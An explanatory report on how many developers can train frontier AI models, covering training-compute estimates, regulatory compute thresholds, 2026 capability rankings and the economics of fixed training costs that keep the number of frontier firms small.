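# How many firms can build frontier AI, and how many will regulation cover as computing gets more efficient

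## What a frontier model is, and three different numbers to count

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time. Firms build chatbots, coding assistants and many other products on these models, but few organisations have enough specialised chips to train one. Several laws place extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. How many firms such laws will cover in a few years depends partly on how fast training gets cheaper. It also depends on what one counts, because "the number of frontier AI firms" can mean at least three things.

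### How a large model is made

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and guesses the next token. At the start of training, the guesses are close to random. Software compares each guess with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens the guesses are good, and to make them the model has had to learn a great deal about language and the world.

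Engineers call this stage pre-training. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They say large training runs usually take two to four months.

A freshly pre-trained model continues text but does not yet answer questions as an assistant would. It learns to do so through further training, called post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds in which Meta trained the model on example answers and then on human preferences between answers. Many newer models also go through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths problems or programming tasks, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once people start using the model, every answer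 takes computation too, but this counts as use rather than training.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. This is a quantity, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 such chips. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, so in practice it would take roughly two to five times as many. Researchers compare these totals by orders of magnitude, or factors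 of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25.

Outsiders rarely see a developer's chip logs. The usual estimate starts from the model instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a guess takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta published the size, training data and training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so the formula can be checked against it. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

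That match is weak evidence for the formula, since Meta may well have used the same one. Erben and colleagues offer better checks. A more detailed calculation for the same model, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more. Another method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Across 23 models for which both methods were possible, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is close for a quantity that spans many orders of magnitude.

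The formula is less reliable for a model right at a legal threshold. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent short of the 10^25 threshold, but this covers only pre-training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, and combined them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Even a modest allowance for that work would put the total above 10^25.

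Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting the compute used in further training, partly because it was usually only about 1 per cent of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. The AI Act's recitals lean towards including it. The 2024 argument about size is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model.

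The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, suggests a much larger share for further training. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips. At an A100's peak speed, that many chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in four weeks, more than double the pre-training figure. Reflection's chips were far newer and faster than the A100, but chips in this kind of training probably run well below peak much of the time. Further training may therefore have used as much compute as pre-training, or more.

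Compute for reinforcement learning also has to be calculated differently. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to write each practice answer, another for comparison with a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training computation, for a total of about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the firm knows the inputs to any of these formulas. Epoch AI, a research organisation, grades its estimates in *Data on AI Models*. The "confident" ones should be right within a factor of 3, the "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and the "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Since 10^25 and 10^26 differ by only a factor of 10, any published count of models above a threshold depends partly on guesses.

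### The scaling relation

Developers spend so much on training compute because the return on it is fairly predictable. Error falls as a power of compute:

L = E + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. C is training compute. E is the loss that remains however much compute one adds, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the size of the loss above E, and the positive exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks as C grows.

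*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that α is small in language models. With a small exponent, even a modest reduction in error takes much more compute. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent cut takes ten times as much compute again, and halving the error above the floor would take about a million times the original compute.

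The relation is an observed regularity, not a theorem. Researchers have repeatedly found the same shape in text, images and other kinds of data (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) is an early example), but the slope varies from one setting to another. Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability in the everyday sense. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined the link between compute and capability more directly, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of performance by 0.79, which would move a model scoring 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

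### Why regulators use training compute

Training compute is useful to a regulator who wants to act before a model's release, because a developer can estimate it before the training run begins and knows it once the run ends, while capability tests need a trained model. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute also correlates strongly with capability at the frontier, where the correlation matters most for this purpose. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance there to training compute. Across all 809 models in their study, however, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation, so it is a much poorer guide to which of two mid-sized models is more capable.

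Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools". Compute thresholds are probably becoming less reliable. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as more of the gains come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer.

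### Three numbers

The *frontier count* is the number of developers whose best models are at or near the highest capability of the day. The threshold rises whenever someone trains a better model, and where to set it is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out, which is easy to apply but largely fixes the count in advance. Bommasani and colleagues define the frontier by capability, and their examples from March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama.

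The *access count* is the number of actors able to reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model of 2024. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve every year, so the price of reaching that level drops and more actors can reach it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. It also describes a performance effect, in which the same improvements let any given budget, including the largest, buy more capability than before. Together, the two effects explain how a capability can spread widely while the leaders stay ahead.

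The *provider count* is the number of legal persons with a model above a legal threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider under the AI Act is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A firm with six models above the threshold counts once, and a developer that stays out of the EU market does not count.

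An invented example shows how the counts can differ. Five developers, A to E, all sell in the EU, and each multiplies the compute of its largest training run by four every year, close to the 4.4 times a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2010. A developer is "near the frontier" if its largest run uses at least one tenth as much compute as the largest run by any developer. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability X to a third of the previous year's level. Compute figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

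| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's largest run | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| B's largest run | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| C's largest run | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| D's largest run | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| E's largest run | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Compute needed for capability X | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Frontier count** | 2 (A, B) | 2 (A, B) | 2 (A, B) |
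| **Access count** | 1 (A) | 3 (A to C) | 5 (A to E) |
| **Provider count** | 2 (A, B) | 3 (A to C) | 4 (A to D) |

The frontier count is the same after three years, even though the number of regulated firms has doubled and every firm in the example can now train a model with capability X. The access and provider counts also include different firms. In year 1 the law covers B, which cannot yet reach X, while in year 3 E can reach X with a training run below the legal threshold.

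The frontier count stays flat because we assume that all five firms grow at the same pace. This result is fragile, because a training run of 8 instead of 6.4 would have put C at the frontier in year 3. The access count is, if anything, too low. If A had released its year-1 model as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, anyone with the necessary hardware could have used capability X. The other two counts would not have changed.

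Real data on models show much the same pattern. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found few models at the leading edge of training compute at any one time, but after the first model at a given scale was trained, others followed at an increasing rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that up to 2028 the number of models above each fixed compute threshold will grow at an accelerating rate, while the number close to the largest training run will stay roughly stable. All of these are counts of models, though, and one developer can account for several.

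## How many developers train frontier models in 2026

In late 2026, between two and eight developers are at the frontier, depending on the definition. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most capable public models, and Google is close enough behind that most counts would include it. Five American developers probably use more computing capacity than any others. If "near the frontier" means within seven months of the best model then available, eight developers qualify, three of them Chinese. Most of the figures behind these counts come from Epoch AI, even where other organisations publish them, so an error in its data could affect several of the counts.

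### Makers of notable models

Far more than eight organisations build AI models of some importance. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which Epoch staff pick for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. For 2025 the list has 95 models from at least twenty organisations. Companies working without university partners made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one.

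OpenAI made 19 of the models on the list, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44 per cent. This is some evidence of concentration, but model counts are a poor way to identify frontier developers. Anthropic made only seven notable models in 2025, and a firm that releases many variants of a mid-sized model can easily rank above one that releases a single very strong model. Stanford HAI also warns that the list was selected manually and is not a census.

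### Computing capacity in use

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so the number a developer can use is one indication of whether it can train such a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five developers were using in December 2025. The estimates cover all chips, owned or rented, used for research, training and serving customers. They are in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

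| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips using Nvidia's specifications and its own assumptions about which generations of chip OpenAI had at each date. As a check, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) divides OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, which media reports put at $16 billion, by plausible hourly prices and gets a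 broadly similar number of chips.

The evidence for the others is more scattered. For Anthropic, it includes an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's memo is not a neutral source, but Anthropic had about 500,000 H100 equivalents at one Indiana campus and rented many more elsewhere, so a total of a million or more seems reasonable. The range for xAI is narrow because most of its chips are in two Memphis data centres that Epoch AI knows well. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips each parent company owns but not how many it gives to its frontier AI division.

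These uncertainties affect the ranking more than the count. Google DeepMind may well have had more capacity than OpenAI. But even xAI, in fifth place, had about a third of OpenAI's capacity, not a large gap in a field that measures compute in factors of ten. I am less sure that there is no sixth member, because Epoch AI knows little about the internal efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, and the explorer has no estimates for Chinese developers.

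The figures are also a year old, and Anthropic has probably closed some of the gap since. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because the world total is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but chips take time to install. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The three developers' medians in the table add up to 3.5 million, which is 22 per cent of the larger total and 30 per cent of the smaller.

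Epoch AI thinks the total is probably still below half after adding Google DeepMind and Meta, but it may be close to half. The medians for all five sum to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million but 51 per cent of 12 million.

The rest of the chips do other work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Gemini. Much of the other half runs internal systems such as recommendations. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips for frontier AI and about half for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Elsewhere, chips run smaller developers' language models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and models for biology or robotics.

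A rich newcomer could therefore rent a large cluster without taking it from the five leaders, although it would have to outbid the cluster's current users. This may not last. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two biggest developers together start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

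### The largest training run

A firm with enough chips for an enormous training run may not use them for one. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between serving users and research and development. In 2024 research and development took a larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A legal compute threshold applies to the training of a particular model, and the public record of how much compute each model used is poor.

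Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders lack the inputs to calculate training compute. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

The available estimates vary widely in quality. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, from the following month, took 6.6 × 10^25. It labels both estimates "speculative", so either could be off by a factor of 30. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 3.3 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. It gives no figure for the leading closed models of 2026.

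If the estimates are right, the one-tenth rule from the earlier example puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, and only xAI and OpenAI of these four developers exceed it. But Grok 4 might have used only 1.5 × 10^26, which is well within the margin of error. The threshold would then be low enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to exceed it too, and Qwen3-Max would exactly match it. GPT-5 might even have used more compute than Grok 4.

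When neither the hardware nor the model's size is public, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. This is reasonable for a rough figure but of little use for checking whether the most capable models also took the most compute, because a developer with an unusually efficient training method would appear to have used more compute than it did.

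The capacity figures give only an upper limit on the size of each developer's training runs. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a tenth of xAI's capacity, running for three months at 40 per cent of peak, would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. All five developers could therefore have trained models far above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Since their capacities differ by less than a factor of three, they could also have carried out runs of similar size, but outsiders do not know whether they did.

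As a result, nobody outside these firms can say with confidence which has carried out the largest training run, or how many have come within a factor of ten of it. Outsiders also can't know how much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead comes from training with more compute and how much comes from using it better. This second unknown arguably matters more, since a lead in methods might be much easier to copy than a lead in chips.

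### Capability scores

Capability is easier to observe, because outsiders can test a model once it is public. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the index's top two models.

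The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 7 points equals about six months of progress. The latest score available for xAI is 156, for Grok 4.6 in August. The best score that month was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, which puts Grok 4.6 about five months behind. The gap to Fable 5.2 is 18 points, or 15 months, but that compares an August model with a November one.

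By the same measure, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about four months behind, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was about five. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro were each about six months behind. The 90 per cent intervals of all five models overlap, so their ranking is uncertain.

Google is closer to the frontier. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the best models scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That puts Google less than three months behind.

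With a cut-off of three months, there are three frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A cut-off of six months adds Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI, and one of seven months adds Meta and DeepSeek, for a total of eight. Other developers are further behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was nine months behind in June, and Medium 3.5, from the French developer Mistral, was about sixteen months behind in April.

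I would not rely heavily on these estimates in months. Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points in a single day, which converts to four more months of lag for every developer that had not matched it. The trend predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range that ended at 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the expected range. If frontier progress has sped up, each point now represents less time than the trend implies.

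Scores also change after a model's release. GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and at 169 by late October, a change equal to two and a half months of progress. The record has also fallen slightly, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page shows a best score of 173. A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

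The August scores may overstate or understate how far behind the trailing developers are. Some of these developers have newer models than the ones above. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 both scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra. One narrow test proves little about general capability, but the August scores may make Meta and xAI look further behind than they are. On the other hand, Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks. If so, the true gap for most of the Chinese developers could be larger.

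A second index gives some support to that worry. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, scored Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. In October the firm introduced a new version of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the weight. On that version, the best model led the best open-weight one by 12 points. Newer closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, surely account for part of the change, but private tests are also harder to prepare for.

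The two indices agree on which firms are at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the new version in October, against 58 for the leader. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, behind only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so a count that left Google out in October would have looked wrong by mid-November.

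### Country

Epoch AI found that every model to lead the capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Kimi K3's four-month gap in July was therefore close to the smallest on record.

The chips are similarly concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. These figures show where the chips are, and their users may be elsewhere because developers can rent chips in another country.

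Other measures make the two countries look much closer. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. It also put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. But a percentage gap is hard to interpret when the scale has no natural zero. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored only about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5, yet that difference amounted to a lag of four months. For counting frontier developers, whether a gap exists matters more than its percentage, and a regulator who wanted to include China's leading developers would have to set the cut-off at four months or more.

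### Developers against yardsticks

The months in the table below compare each model with the best one available when it was scored. The training estimates are for the models named, several of which are much older than their developer's current best.

| Developer | Country | Chips in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Published estimate of training compute (FLOP) | Capability score, 2026 | Months behind |
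|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 1.19 million | 3.3 × 10^25 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 174 (November) | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | 1.74 million | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | about 174 (November) | about 0 |
| Google | US | 1.58 million | none for recent models | 166 (October) | 3 |
| xAI | US | 0.62 million | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 156 (August) | 5 |
| Meta | US | 1.00 million | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 155 (August) | 6 |
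| Moonshot AI | China | no estimate | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 157 (July) | 4 |
| Alibaba | China | no estimate | 1.5 × 10^25 (Qwen3-Max) | 156 (August) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | no estimate | 9.7 × 10^24 (V4-Pro) | 155 (August) | 6 |

OpenAI is the only developer for which there is evidence of being at the frontier on every measure, and the evidence on training compute is two speculative estimates. Anthropic and Google are at the frontier in capacity and capability, and very likely in training compute too, but no recent figures confirm this. My best estimate is that only these three developers are at the frontier in late 2026.

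The other five qualify on only some measures. xAI has the computing capacity and the largest estimated run in the table, but its best scored model was five months behind the frontier. Meta has more chips than xAI but wasn't any closer. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek qualify only on a looser capability cut-off, and nobody has published comparable figures for their chips. DeepSeek matched Meta's score with an update of a model whose pre-training used an estimated fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

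## Why the cost of training keeps the number of developers small

Few firms are at the frontier, mainly because staying there costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on chips and data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's is growing about threefold from a higher base, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

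Part of this money pays for answering users' questions, an expense a newcomer without users would not have. But a newcomer would still need chips, electricity, researchers, data and many experiments before it had anything to sell.

### What a newcomer has to buy

Chips are the biggest cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans of $34.5 billion that pay for Anthropic's use of just over one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion pay for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment, or roughly $11 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of working capacity therefore costs something like $45 billion. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

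A newcomer could rent chips instead, but rents are high. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for xAI's older Memphis data centre and part of the newer one, and Epoch AI thinks this may include a large premium. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. New supply has not kept up with the leaders. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page.

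A data centre needs permits and a large grid connection, which take time as well as money to obtain for an empty plot of land. Anthropic's cloud partner Fluidstack avoided this delay by working with several developers that already had suitable sites, so construction could proceed at all of them at once.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic each have thousands of employees, though Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* lists far more at Google DeepMind. Leading researchers can command very high pay. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, it offered some of them enormous packages, but a year later its best scored model was still about six months behind the frontier, so money and chips evidently aren't enough.

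Developers publish even less about what they pay for data. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the most important kind of data has changed. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training on more human-written text. Since then they have relied more on reinforcement learning, which needs virtual environments for the model to practise in. A newcomer can't collect these environments from the web, so it has to build or buy them.

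Before the final training run, a developer also runs many smaller experiments to find out which methods work. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. Published costs of single training runs leave out most of this spending. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, its late-2024 model, at just over $5 million, but that excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib accept this but argue that, now the research exists, anyone can train a model as good as V3 for about the same price. That is plausible for V3, but nobody has published the methods behind the best models of late 2026.

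### From fixed costs to a number of firms

Nearly all spending on training comes before the first sale and does not depend on how many customers the model attracts. The developer can then copy the trained model's parameters to another data centre at almost no cost, although running the copies costs money.

The high fixed cost of training favours large firms. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. High fixed costs do not always lead to a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. If one factory can make all the balls the world wants, building a second wastes money. But once the first is full, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first factory's owner could.

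A textbook model gives a rough idea of how many firms a market can support. Suppose that customers spend a total of S a year on a product, whatever its price, and that N identical firms sell it. Each firm then has revenue of S/N. Each also decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, an assumption that goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot. Under these conditions, the profit margin works out at 1/N of the price, so it is a half with two firms and a tenth with ten. Before fixed costs, each firm earns

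(S/N) × (1/N) = S/N²

New firms enter as long as this is more than the annual fixed cost, F. Entry stops when S/N² = F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

If the market (S) is $100 billion and each firm's fixed cost (F) is $4 billion, five firms fit. Each has revenue of $20 billion and keeps a fifth of it, just enough to cover its fixed cost. With a sixth firm, each would earn only $2.8 billion before fixed costs, and all six would lose money. If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, to $400 billion and $16 billion, five firms still fit. If only the fixed cost falls, to $1 billion, ten firms fit. The fixed cost has to fall by three quarters for the number of firms to double, because new firms push down prices as well as taking customers.

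The formula rests on strong assumptions. Real developers are not identical, their AI models differ, and customers probably spend more in total as prices fall. The formula also assumes that every firm covers its costs, which investors in AI have not insisted on so far. If firms compete harder on price than Cournot assumed, margins are thinner and fewer firms survive. The formula is still useful for showing how the number of firms changes when the market and the fixed cost grow at different rates.

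### When rivals set the fixed cost

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) distinguishes industries where technology determines the fixed cost from those where competition does. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more, so a bigger market has room for more producers. A soft-drink maker can always spend more on advertising to take customers from its rivals. Those customers are worth more in a bigger market, so all the firms spend more as the market grows. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, endogenous because it results from competition and sunk because a firm that fails cannot recover the money. Research spending can have the same effect as advertising.

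In the formula, F then rises with S. If every firm has to spend 4 per cent of the market's total revenue to keep up, N = √(1/0.04) = 5, however large the market becomes. Sutton found this pattern when he compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Large markets could have many small producers if firms advertised little, but a few firms kept a large share of even the biggest markets when they advertised heavily.

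Frontier AI has grown fast enough for a rough test of the formula. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose fiftyfold, from about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. If the fixed cost had stayed the same, the formula would give about seven times as many firms, but the number of firms has not grown nearly that much.

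The fixed cost has risen about as fast as revenue. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, and OpenAI spent about half of its $16 billion cloud bill on research and development, for an average of about $6 billion. The two firms' combined revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of 2025, which gives N = √(30/6), or 2.2. If half of Anthropic's $40 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending goes to research and development in 2026, the average will be $22.5 billion, and with revenue of $105 billion the formula again gives 2.2. The close match is partly luck. If only a third of the compute went to research and development, the answer for 2026 would be 2.6. The calculation also leaves out staff costs and Google's revenue, but no reasonable adjustment would raise the answer to ten.

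Sutton's theory also requires buyers to reward a better product, and AI customers seem to. You and Bye cite estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, more than half of which goes to the two developers with the best models. Every other dedicated developer they mention, including Mistral and the Chinese ones, had annualised revenue below $1 billion at last report. Some of these developers give their models away, which lowers their revenue, but a gap this wide suggests that customers will pay a lot for the best models.

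The theory also fits AI less well because it assumes that fixed spending accounts for most of the gain in quality. In AI, a good deal of the gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each answer, and that cost rises with every user. A smaller developer with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by spending more per question, and it only has to spend the money when a customer is paying.

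It is also unclear whether the present firms can all survive. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, cites a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but these can't be the main reason because they were smaller than Anthropic's revenue. The firm's $12.1 billion loss in the same quarter of 2025 was more than its estimated expenses for that whole year. Much of both losses probably came from accounting charges that involved no spending in the quarter, so the losses are poor evidence that three frontier developers are too many.

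### Korinek and Vipra, and the case against them

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have made the best-known argument that AI will become concentrated. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers but identifies economies of scale and scope that could weaken that competition later. Economies of scope arise because one general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate contracts, so a developer earns money in many markets from a single training run.

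Korinek and Vipra have two main worries about competition. One is that the market could tip towards a single firm, for instance if a popular model brings in user data that makes the next model even better. The other is vertical integration, in which a firm uses its strength in one part of the industry, such as cloud computing, to gain control of another.

The market looks less likely to tip towards a single firm than it did. ChatGPT started with far more users, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's accounting method makes its figure look larger by comparison, but Anthropic has at least caught up. Goldstein and Salib's explanation is that user data matters less now that developers improve models through reinforcement learning in environments they build themselves.

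Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is cheap relative to the market, but they understate a competitor's fixed costs by counting one training run and leaving out the experiments. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving OpenAI's users at about $5 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. By comparison, half of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill was about $8 billion, or roughly 60 per cent of its revenue.

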